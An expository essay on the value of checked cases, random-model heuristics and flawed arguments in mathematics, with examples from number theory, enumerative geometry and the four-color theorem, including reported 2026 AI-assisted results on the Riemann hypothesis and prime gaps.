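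The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous recent example, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even integers. Mathematicians had checked more than 12 trillion zeros before anyone had a proof, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). On November 13, 2026, theHigherGeometer described a Lean project that had used over 240,000 hours of processor time to formally verify the hypothesis for a small part of this range, the zeros with imaginary part up to 10^8.

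One week later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with AI, released a Lean proof that covers every zero. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Several independent programs had checked it, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. The 12 trillion checked zeros had suggested the correct conclusion, but the false belief about li(x) had held at nearly a million times as many values.

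### When checked cases are good evidence

The number of checked cases matters less than whether any of them would probably have failed if the claim were false. A false claim can hold in every case checked and fail only at a larger scale. Computing the first seven Borwein integrals, or seven million digits of one of them, does not test what happens once the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … passes 1. Checking that π(x) stays below li(x) up to 10^19 is a weak test because that range covers so few cycles of the waves in the difference between the two functions.

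The choice of cases can also mislead. Granville and Martin give a table counting primes that leave a remainder of 3 or 1 when divided by 4. Pafnuty Chebyshev had remarked in 1853 that the first kind seemed more common. The first kind is ahead in all 22 rows of the table, from 100 to 100,000. But every row is at a round number, and Granville and Martin then admit that they "cheated". The second kind takes the lead at 26,861 and loses it again at the next prime, 26,863. A complete check up to 27,000 would have found this exception, which the table misses despite going almost four times as far.

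If we know enough about the type of pattern, a few cases can even amount to a proof. Take the formula

1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (n(n + 1)/2)²

Both sides are polynomials of degree four in n, the left side because adding up consecutive cubes always gives such a polynomial. Two polynomials of degree four that agree at five points agree everywhere. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both sides give 0, 1, 9, 36 and 100, so the formula is true for every n. The number of regions in the circle is also a polynomial of degree four, and it matches 2^(n − 1) at five points too. But 2^(n − 1) is not a polynomial, so the five matches do not guarantee a sixth.

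## Arguments that treat numbers as if they were random

When nobody can prove a claim, mathematicians can gather evidence for it by checking cases or by making heuristic arguments, many of which treat fixed facts about numbers as chance events. For example, 10,007 is either prime or not, but we can still say that a number of its size has about a one in nine chance of being prime, and use that probability in calculations.

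Such calculations usually rest on what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. If we know of no relation between two quantities, we treat them as unrelated until someone finds a reason to link them. Nothing earlier in the argument justifies this step, so a grader who insisted on sound reasoning would have to reject the argument. Yet number theorists rely on such arguments to decide what to believe. Terence Tao writes that random models let number theorists "confidently predict the answer to a large proportion of the open problems" even though they have no clear way to prove those answers (quoted in Schneider, 2026).

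### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many such pairs. By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. If the two events are independent, both happen with probability about 1/(ln N)^2, so we should expect about N/(ln N)^2 pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases.

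The same argument gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair in which both numbers are prime.

In a 2012 blog post, Tao stated two rules that cover both cases. His "basic heuristic" is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. If there is an obvious correlation but nobody suspects any others, his "advanced heuristic" is to account for its cause and treat the events as otherwise independent.

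For twin primes, the cause is divisibility by small primes. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that a prime p divides neither would be (1 − 1/p)^2. For p = 2 that is 1/4, but the true chance is 1/2, because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. This doubles the estimate. For an odd prime p, two of the p possible remainders of x make one of the numbers a multiple of p, so the true chance is 1 − 2/p. Dividing this by (1 − 1/p)^2 gives 1 − 1/(p − 1)^2, which is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. The product of these factors over all odd primes is the twin prime constant, C = 0.660…, and the corrected estimate is

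2C N/(ln N)^2 ≈ 1.32 N/(ln N)^2

For x and x + 1, the same correction gives zero at the first step, because 2 never divides neither of them.

The corrected estimate is very accurate if we replace N/(ln N)^2 with the area under the curve 1/(ln t)^2, which accounts for primes being more common among smaller numbers. It then gives 440,368 twin prime pairs below 10^8, and the actual number is 440,312.

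Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. The first is by chance. For example, we should expect about 1.6 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. The second is that someone may find a relation the argument overlooked. The calculated probabilities account only for chance, which is how the argument about x and x + 1 could lead to a probability of 1 for a false conclusion.

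A proof is much harder to find, because it must rule out every relation that could matter. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart, and other mathematicians reduced this to 246 the following year. In September 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, announced a reduction to 186 with the help of GPT-6 Astra. In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Su said that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still far off. Even assuming another unproved conjecture, this approach reaches only 6, and reaching 2 would require overcoming a basic limitation of the methods.

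### Counting sums of powers

We can use a similar argument to predict whether an equation has solutions. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose we look for solutions of size about M. There are roughly M^3 ways to choose a, b and c, and a^n + b^n − c^n is a whole number of size up to about M^n. If it is about equally likely to take any value in that range, it equals zero about once in M^n tries, so we should expect about M^(3 − n) solutions.

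To cover all sizes, we keep doubling M and add up the results. For n = 2, each doubling adds more solutions than the last. For n = 3, each adds about the same number, so there should be infinitely many solutions but very few of any given size. For n = 4 or more, each doubling adds at most about half as many as the last, so the total is finite.

Christiano and colleagues work through a more careful version, which goes back to Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam. Take n = 4 and a = 6, with b no larger than a. The sum 6^4 + b^4 must then lie above 6^4 = 1,296 and be at most twice that, which leaves 1,296 possible values. Only one of these, 7^4 = 2,401, is a fourth power. There are six sums, one for each b, and if they were random values in that range, the chance that one of them equals 2,401 would be 6/1,296, or about 0.5 percent. Combining the chances for every a gives a 2.8 percent probability that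 any solution exists for n = 4. The probability is 0.14 percent for n = 5 and 0.005 percent for all higher exponents together.

We can refine the estimate for n = 4. The difference 7^4 − 6^4 = 1,105 is not a fourth power, so a = 6 gives no solution and the probability falls to 2.3 percent. Leaving out multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4 percent. Fourth powers are also more common near the bottom of each range and leave only certain remainders when divided by 5, and accounting for both raises it to 2.2 percent. The corrections are small and partly cancel out. After checking a modest number of small cases, Christiano and colleagues estimate a 99.99 percent probability that there are no solutions for any exponent above 3, which agrees with the theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

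Euler's sum of powers conjecture is a harder test because the argument contradicted a respected mathematician. Euler thought it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. With k powers on the left side there are k + 1 unknowns, so the expected number of solutions of size M is about M^(k + 1 − n). When k = n − 1, a case Euler's conjecture rules out, this is M^0. Each doubling of M therefore adds about the same number of solutions, and there should be infinitely many, though very sparse.

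The argument was right about fifth powers, where Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published the counterexample for 144^5 in 1966. It was also right about fourth powers. Noam Elkies proved in 1988 that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and Roger Frye found the smallest:

95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4

Nobody could have found this by hand, which helps explain why the conjecture lasted two centuries. Nobody knows of a counterexample for sixth or higher powers, but this is only weak evidence for Euler's conjecture, since the argument predicts that counterexamples are rare.

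### What the count misses for cubes

The argument is wrong for a^3 + b^3 = c^3. It predicts infinitely many solutions, about three of them with a and b below a million, but there are none. The failure is easy to miss in the data, because even if the argument were right, a search below a million would have about a 5 percent chance of finding no solutions.

The argument goes wrong by treating possible solutions of different sizes as independent. If a^3 + b^3 = c^3 and a is greater than b, then

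[b(2a^3 + b^3)]^3 + [c(a^3 − b^3)]^3 = [a(a^3 + 2b^3)]^3

so a single solution would lead to an endless series of larger ones. The identity comes from geometry. Dividing the equation by c^3 gives a point with rational coordinates on the curve X^3 + Y^3 = 1, and the tangent line at that point meets the curve again at another rational point. Christiano and colleagues use a related identity and explain that a careful analysis can run the process in reverse. Every large solution would have to come from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

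It is hard to know in advance whether an equation has hidden structure of this kind. The obstacle is easy to find in x^4 + 3y^4 + 9z^4 = 27w^4, which has as many unknowns as Euler's equation for fourth powers, so the count again predicts infinitely many sparse solutions. But in any solution x must be a multiple of 3, and then so must y, z and w in turn. Dividing all four by 3 gives a smaller solution, and since positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever, the equation has no solutions in them. The obstacle is much harder to find in 5x^3 + 9y^3 + 10z^3 + 12w^3 = 0. The count predicts plenty of solutions and no argument from remainders rules them out, but J. W. S. Cassels and Michael Guy proved in 1966 that the only whole-number solution is all zeros.

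### Coin tosses and the Riemann hypothesis

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number. So μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) over all n up to x.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every positive ε, |M(x)| is eventually less than x^(1/2 + ε). The two are linked because the series μ(1)/1^s + μ(2)/2^s + μ(3)/3^s + … equals 1/ζ(s), where ζ is the zeta function. A zero of ζ with real part β above ½ would make M(x) reach almost x^β again and again.

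About 61 percent of whole numbers have a nonzero μ. If fair coin tosses decided their signs, M(x) would be the position of a random walk after about 0.61x steps, and its typical distance from zero would be about 0.78√x. In an infinite walk, the distance exceeds every fixed multiple of √x infinitely often, but it eventually stays below x^(1/2 + ε). By this argument, the Riemann hypothesis should be true, but not the slightly stronger conjecture Franz Mertens made in 1897, that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1.

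Checking cases did not distinguish between the two claims. Mertens had checked his up to 10,000, and Greg Hurst later found no exception up to 10^16. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that M(x) exceeds 1.06√x for infinitely many x. Like the gap between π(x) and li(x), M(x)/√x is a sum of waves that come from the zeros of the zeta function. Odlyzko and te Riele computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits and showed that enough of the largest waves eventually line up. They did not find a specific x, but Tadej Kotnik and te Riele showed in 2006 that an exception occurs below e^(1.59 × 10^40).

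Alpöge's proof, which he produced with Anthropic's model Claude, confirmed the prediction about the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean community blog. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that almost nobody had thought the hypothesis was false.

The argument reached the right conclusion about both claims, but its picture of M(x) is inaccurate. M(x) stays much closer to zero than a walk based on real coin tosses would. Such a walk would have had less than a one in a million chance of staying within √x all the way to 10^16. Its largest values grow like √x times the square root of ln ln x, while Steve Gonek conjectured that those of M(x) grow only like √x times (ln ln ln x)^(5/4). Both factors increase without limit, so both imply that Mertens was wrong, but they give very different estimates of where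 the first exception might be.

### Cramér's model and Maier's theorem

In 1936 Harald Cramér turned this way of thinking into a general method. He imagined a random set that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If a statement is almost certainly true of the random set, the model suggests that it is true of the primes.

Without corrections, the model misses the factor of 1.32 for twin primes. It also fails, less obviously, for short intervals. Ekedahl explains in *Prime number heuristics* that the model predicts about (ln x)^(N − 1) primes between x and x + (ln x)^N for any fixed N above 2. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false. For each N, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval has more primes than predicted by at least some fixed percentage, and others for which it has fewer. This surprised number theorists, who had trusted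 the model for such questions for about fifty years.

A simpler count, of the numbers up to z^2 that have no prime factor up to z, shows the source of the error. If divisibility by different primes were independent, the share of such numbers would be the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p up to z, which is about 0.56/ln z. But apart from 1, these numbers are exactly the primes between z and z^2, and their share is about 0.50/ln z, so the estimate that assumes independence is about 12 percent too high. For intervals of length z^3, z^4 and so on, the error gets smaller but never disappears for good, and at some lengths the estimate is too low.

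Maier used this error to derive one about primes. His argument uses a grid in which each row is a short interval that starts just after a multiple of P, the product of all primes up to z. All the numbers in a column leave the same remainder when divided by P. If that remainder shares a factor with P, the column contains at most one prime. The other columns contain nearly equal numbers of primes. But the number of these other columns differs from the independent estimate, so the average row has too many or too few primes, and at least one row must be as far off as the average.

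Such intervals are rare. Atle Selberg had shown that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, Cramér's prediction holds for almost all x once the intervals are long enough compared with (ln x)^2. The 2026 proof establishes Selberg's result without that assumption. Maier's theorem still stands, so the model's prediction is correct for typical intervals but fails for exceptional ones.

It also makes the primes too irregular. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Probabilistic models for primes and large gaps*, compare how far the counts of primes and of members of Cramér's random set stray from li(x). The average squared distance is about x/ln x for the random set, but at most a constant times x/(ln x)^2 for the primes. So the primes, like the values of M(x), fluctuate less than coin tosses do. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, reports computational evidence that a corrected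 model fits twin primes better than it fits the primes.

Cramér also used his model to conjecture that the largest gaps between consecutive primes near a large x are about (ln x)^2. *Large gaps in sets of primes and other sequences I* contrasts this with Andrew Granville's 1995 conjecture, made after Maier's theorem, that some gaps reach at least about 1.12 (ln x)^2. Computed gaps don't help decide between the two conjectures. One of the largest for its size, the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371, is only 0.92 (ln x)^2, which is compatible with both.

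*Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) presents a newer model that includes more of the structure of the primes. It uses a sieve to produce a random set. For each prime p up to some limit, the model picks a remainder at random and deletes every number that leaves that remainder when divided by p. The numbers left are random, but they obey the kind of divisibility rule that makes the uncorrected twin prime estimate wrong.

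### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published two conjectures about primes that seemed reasonable. The first extends the corrected twin prime estimate to other patterns of primes, such as x, x + 2, x + 6. The pattern x, x + 2, x + 4 occurs only once, as 3, 5, 7, because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that every pattern without such an obstacle occurs infinitely often, and they gave a formula for how often.

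The second conjecture is that π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y) for all x, y ≥ 2, which means that no later run of y consecutive numbers contains more primes than the first y numbers do. This is plausible because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved in 1974 that the two conjectures contradict each other. There are 2π(y/2) numbers from −y/2 to y/2 that are a prime or minus a prime. For large y, this is more than π(y), because primes are denser in the first half of the numbers up to y than in the second. With some care over the smallest primes, Hensley and Richards turned these numbers into a pattern that has no divisibility obstacle, fits in an interval of length y and has more than π(y) members. If the first conjecture is true, there are infinitely many places where every member of this pattern is prime, and each is a counterexample to the second.

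Thomas Engelsma later found an explicit example by computer. The first 3,159 whole numbers include 446 primes, but a pattern of 447 numbers without an obstacle fits into the same length. The first conjecture predicts that primes form this pattern only among numbers with well over 100 digits, so checking small cases could hardly have exposed the conflict.

Number theorists generally expect the second conjecture to be the false one, since the first agrees closely with counts of many patterns and rests on an argument that explains them. But Hensley and Richards showed only that at least one of the two must be false. The first conjecture was also still unproved in September 2026, because it includes the twin prime conjecture, which nobody had proved.

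### Trying to make the arguments precise

Christiano and colleagues looked at a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without precise rules for these arguments, it is hard to rule out their own bias or to know how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion.

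Simply adding corrections to a random model doesn't provide such rules. If we may prove whichever property of the primes we choose and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, we can reach any conclusion we want by choosing carefully.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A program that checks proofs says nothing until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator always gives an answer and revises it as new arguments arrive. They want it to have six properties:

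- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If it receives a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X is at least 0.
- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change the estimate.
- If no argument gives a reason to link X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

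The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has said exactly what counts as irrelevant or as a reason to link two quantities. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

Simple estimation methods soon fail. One is to guess the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound proved so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The method gives an estimate of ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the four quantities is 1 and the others are 0, so the total should be 1. Christiano and colleagues also tried a method that tracks chosen correlations as it works through a calculation, but it often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

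Even a perfect estimator's estimates would sometimes become less accurate after it received a valid argument. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any of the 20 digits is computed, a sensible guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. But the correct total is 78, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

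Someone who chooses which facts to present can distort the estimate much more. Nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If the estimator is given proofs of only those nine, its estimate rises to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, even though every proof is correct.

The 2024 paper proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates in some situation would usually be too low, it should already have raised them. In one version of this requirement, the errors must average zero over a given collection of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. Christiano, Hilton and their colleagues tested the idea on products of normally distributed random variables. They proved that computing such an estimate, if it must also be linear in the predictors, is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting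 the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions, but the paper leaves the general case open.

In 2025 Eric Neyman, who co-wrote both papers, proposed a narrower conjecture about whether large coincidences always have an explanation. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn different strings of 3n bits into different strings of the same length. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the outputs were random, about 2^n of these inputs would give outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectures that some efficient program can verify a short explanation for every circuit for which none do, but accepts no explanation for at least 99 percent of random circuits.

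## Calculations and proofs with missing or false steps

Number theorists who treat the primes as random know that they are leaving something unproved. Many other mathematicians have published calculations and proofs with a gap or a false step that they didn't notice or didn't think serious, and some of their results were still right.

### Euler's sum of reciprocal squares

In 1650 Pietro Mengoli asked for the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers n. Jakob Bernoulli failed to find it and, as *Dances between continuous and discrete* (2019) recounts, asked anyone who succeeded to let him know. Euler found the answer, π²/6, in 1734.

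His argument starts from a fact about polynomials. If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0 and its roots are r, s, t and so on, then it equals (1 − x/r)(1 − x/s)(1 − x/t)…, with one factor for each root. Euler applied this to an infinite series:

sin(x)/x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

This function equals 1 at x = 0, and its roots are π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. The factors for π and −π multiply to 1 − x²/π², and the other pairs behave the same way, so

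sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

To get an x² term on the right, we take the x² part of one factor and the 1 from all the others. The coefficient of x² is therefore −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². The coefficient in the series is −1/6, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Comparing the coefficients of x⁴ in the same way gives 1 + 1/16 + 1/81 + … = π⁴/90.

But sin(x)/x is not a polynomial, and the rule about roots does not hold for infinite series in general. Suppose we multiply the function by e^x, which is never zero. The new function also equals 1 at x = 0 and has exactly the same roots, so Euler's method gives it the same product and the same coefficients, 0 for x and −1/6 for x². In fact

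e^x sin(x)/x = 1 + x + x²/3 + …

Anyone who used this function in Euler's argument would conclude that the sum of the reciprocal squares is −π²/3, although every term is positive.

Euler still had good reasons to trust his answer. *On the sums of series of reciprocals*, which he presented to the St. Petersburg Academy in December 1735, describes two tests. In one, he checked the answer against the sum, which he had already calculated to nearly 20 decimal places. Adding terms directly would have taken far too long, because the error after N terms is about 1/N, but a summation formula he was developing estimates the rest. The first ten terms add up to 1.549768, and the formula puts the remainder at 1/10 − 1/200 + 1/6,000 − …. Those three corrections bring the total to 1.644934, which is correct to six decimal places. When Euler multiplied his more precise value by six and took the square root,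 he got 3.141592653589793238, which agrees with π in every digit.

For the second test, he applied the method to a problem with a known answer. The equation sin x = 1 has the roots π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2, −7π/2 and so on, each of them twice. Writing the equation as 1 − x + x³/6 − … = 0 and comparing the coefficients of x gives

(4/π)(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) = 1

so the series in brackets equals π/4, as Gottfried Leibniz had found in the 1670s. Euler offered this as confirmation for readers who thought his method "not reliable enough".

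The first test is overwhelming evidence for the answer, since a wrong formula is very unlikely to match π to 18 decimal places. The second is some evidence for the method, but two successes with the sine function can't show that it works for other functions, and it fails for e^x sin(x)/x.

In 1876 Karl Weierstrass identified what was missing from Euler's argument. A function given by a power series that converges everywhere equals a product built from its roots times a factor e^g(x), which has no roots. Euler had assumed this factor is 1. In 1893 Hadamard proved that the growth of the function limits what g can be. Both sin(x)/x and e^x sin(x)/x grow slowly enough that g(x) must be a constant times x. For sin(x)/x the constant is 0, because the function has the same value at x and −x. For e^x sin(x)/x it is 1. Euler's argument also needs every root, including complex ones. He listed only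 the real roots, but the sine function has no others.

### Steiner's conics

A conic is a curve defined by a quadratic equation in x and y, such as an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola. In 1848 Jakob Steiner asked how many conics are tangent to five given conics in general position, and answered 7,776. The correct number is 3,264.

Breiding, Sturmfels and Timme (2019), in *3264 Conics in a Second*, explain how Steiner got his number. A quadratic equation in x and y has six coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the curve, so five numbers are enough to specify a conic. Being tangent to a given conic imposes one degree-six equation on these numbers, so five given conics give five equations in five unknowns. By Bézout's theorem, such a system has 6^5 = 7,776 solutions if we include complex solutions and solutions at infinity and count repeated ones separately.

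The theorem requires a finite number of solutions, and Steiner's equations have infinitely many. The equation (x + y − 1)² = 0 is quadratic, so it qualifies as a conic, although it describes a line counted twice. Under Steiner's equations, two conics are tangent if they meet at a double point, and a double line meets every conic only at double points. Every double line therefore satisfies all five equations without being a solution to the problem. *Oriented Cohomology Rings of Some Moduli Spaces via Blowups* (2026) calls these lines "excess" solutions.

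Testing the method on an easier problem would have exposed the mistake. Tangency to a given line is a condition of degree two, so Steiner's method gives 2^5 = 32 conics tangent to five lines. There is only one. Geometers of his time could work this out because five points in general position determine one conic, and points and lines are symmetric in projective geometry. The extra solutions are again double lines.

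Michel Chasles found the correct number in 1864. In a modern derivation that Breiding and colleagues describe, we flatten each given conic until it is almost a double line. Any conic tangent to the flattened one must then nearly pass through a certain point on that line or be nearly tangent to the line. Each possibility counts twice, which gives a factor of 2^5 = 32 for the five conics. We then count the conics that satisfy each combination of point and line conditions.

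| Points to pass through | Lines to be tangent to | Combinations | Conics for each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 102, and 32 × 102 = 3,264. This sketch also needs a proof that double lines no longer interfere. Geometers prove this by replacing the space of all conics with one designed to exclude double lines. We can now also check the number with a program by Breiding and colleagues, which computes all 3,264 conics in about a second for almost any five conics a user enters.

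### Curves on the quintic threefold

In 1991 physicists and mathematicians disagreed about another count. The quintic threefold is a three-dimensional space defined by an equation of degree five in four-dimensional projective space, with complex numbers as coordinates. It contains rational curves, which are given by polynomial formulas in one parameter. Geometers sort these curves by degree. They had shown that a general quintic contains 2,875 curves of degree one (lines) and 609,250 of degree two (conics), but they did not know how many it contains of degree three.

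The physicists Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes approached the problem through string theory. The theory requires six extra dimensions, which can form a space called a Calabi-Yau manifold, and the quintic is one example. Physicists suspected that these manifolds come in "mirror" pairs, which have different shapes but lead to the same physics. A certain physical quantity is very hard to calculate on the quintic, because every rational curve adds a correction. On the mirror manifold there are no such corrections, so the physicists calculated the quantity there and translated the result back. They got a series that begins

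5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

If n_d is the number of rational curves of degree d, this series should equal the following formula, which Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, also gives:

5 + Σ n_d d³ q^d/(1 − q^d)

The coefficient of q is n_1, so n_1 = 2,875. The coefficient of q² is n_1 + 8n_2, which gives n_2 = 609,250. These values of n_1 and n_2 match the known counts. The coefficient of q³ is n_1 + 27n_3, so n_3 = 317,206,375.

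At the time, nobody had proved mirror symmetry, and the formula was also uncertain. *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, Morrison's explanation for mathematicians, says that the physicists had derived the formula only roughly, from some assumptions. Their main evidence was that the counts came out as whole numbers. Finding n_k requires dividing by k³, which is 1,000 for n_10. If the first ten coefficients were arbitrary whole numbers, the chance that every division would be exact is only about 1 in 5 × 10^19. Morrison thought the argument had a "numerological flavor". It makes a coincidence very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the whole numbers count curves. The evidence for that came from the matches at degrees one and two.

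Meanwhile, the mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme were using algebraic geometry to count the degree-three curves. *Rational Curves on Calabi-Yau Threefolds* (2014) outlines this kind of calculation. It starts with a space in which each point represents a curve of the chosen degree, whether or not the curve lies on the quintic. Only finitely many of these curves lie on the quintic, and intersection theory gives their number. The method was well founded but needed a computer. Their answer was 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' number. *Forgotten Motives* (2014) records that both groups presented their results at a meeting in Berkeley.

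Candelas recalled the dispute in an interview with SMRI (2024), a mathematical research institute in Sydney. Algebraic geometers tended to side with Ellingsrud and Strømme because they understood the method, and physicists with the other side. By his account, the dispute took a year to settle. Ellingsrud and Strømme then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375. The geometer Herb Clemens emailed the news with the words "Physics wins." Morrison's guide records both stages, with "Not any more!!" following a remark about difficulties with n_3.

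The less rigorous argument gave the right number, while a programming error made the more rigorous method give a wrong one. Once the two methods agreed, each was strong evidence for the other, since they had little in common and another programming error was very unlikely to produce exactly the physicists' number. People who know what answer to expect may stop looking for mistakes when they reach it, but later results removed that worry. Maxim Kontsevich confirmed the physicists' count for degree four, 242,467,530,000, and Alexander Givental proved their general statement in 1996, according to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024).

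### Ramanujan's formulas

In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught clerk in Madras, began sending Hardy long lists of formulas, mostly without proofs. Many were correct and new. A paper he published the next year includes this series, with little explanation of how he found it:

1/π = (2√2/9801) Σ (4k)! (1103 + 26390k) / ((k!)^4 396^(4k))

The sum starts at k = 0. The first term gives 3.14159273 for π, and each further term adds about eight correct digits. In 1985 Bill Gosper used the series to compute more than 17 million digits, although nobody had yet proved the formula. His digits agreed with those others had computed from proved formulas. Jonathan and Peter Borwein published a proof in 1987.

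Ramanujan's claims about primes were much less successful. He told Hardy that he had a function that differed from π(x), the number of primes up to x, by at most a small amount, however large x became. The function comes from solving Riemann's relation between prime powers and li(x) for π(x), and it is an excellent approximation. Its error is 29 at one million and 97 at 100 million. But at 10^22 it is more than 127 million, and Littlewood's 1914 work implies that the error has no upper limit.

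Ramanujan made a similar mistake when he estimated how many numbers up to x are squares or sums of two squares. His leading term was right, and Edmund Landau had already proved it in 1908. But Ramanujan thought the error was on the order of √(x/ln x), when it is on the order of x/(ln x)^(3/2), which is far larger for large x.

Hardy wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and had only a vague idea of what a proof was. He blamed Ramanujan's errors about primes on his ignorance of complex analysis, and described Ramanujan's theory as "what the theory might be if the Zeta-function had no complex zeros". Those zeros produce the waves in π(x), so a theory without them omits the main source of error. The waves are small in the range where primes could be counted by hand, so numerical checks would not have revealed the mistake. Euler had also overlooked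 the possibility of complex roots, but the function he was working with, sine, has none.

### Wrong proofs of true theorems

Checking the result helps even less when the theorem is true and only the proof is wrong. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890.

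Kempe supposed that some maps need five colors and considered one with as few countries as possible. Every map has a country with at most five neighbors. If we remove that country by shrinking it to a point, four colors are enough for the rest. We can then put the country back and color it if its neighbors use at most three colors. If they use all four, we have to recolor some of them.

To do this, Kempe used chains of two colors. For example, we start from a yellow neighbor of the missing country and take every country we can reach by passing only through yellow and red ones. If we swap yellow and red throughout this chain, neighboring countries still have different colors. If the chain contains no red neighbor of the missing country, the swap frees yellow for that country.

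This works when the missing country has four neighbors. The false step comes in the case of five. Suppose that their colors, in order around the missing country, are yellow, blue, red, green and blue. If either the yellow-red chain from the yellow neighbor misses the red neighbor or the yellow-green chain misses the green one, a single swap frees yellow. Otherwise, Kempe argued as follows:

1. Together with the missing country, the yellow-red chain contains a ring that separates the first blue neighbor from the green one. We can therefore swap blue and green in the chain that starts at the first blue neighbor, which turns it green without affecting the green neighbor.
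2. The yellow-green chain contains a ring that separates the second blue neighbor from the red one. We can therefore swap blue and red in the chain that starts at the second blue neighbor, which turns it red without affecting the red neighbor.
3. No neighbor is blue any longer, so we can color the missing country blue.

Either swap is fine by itself, but Kempe did both. The two rings can cross at a yellow country, and then the first swap may change a green country in the second ring to blue. That opens a gap in the second ring. The blue-red chain can pass through the gap to the red neighbor, and the second swap then turns that neighbor blue.

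Heawood gave a map of 25 countries on which Kempe's proof fails. Four colors are enough for that map too, so it is a counterexample to the proof but not to the theorem. Successfully coloring maps, however many, would not have revealed the flaw. Heawood also used Kempe's chains to prove that five colors are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, following Kempe's general plan and using a computer to handle well over a thousand arrangements of countries.

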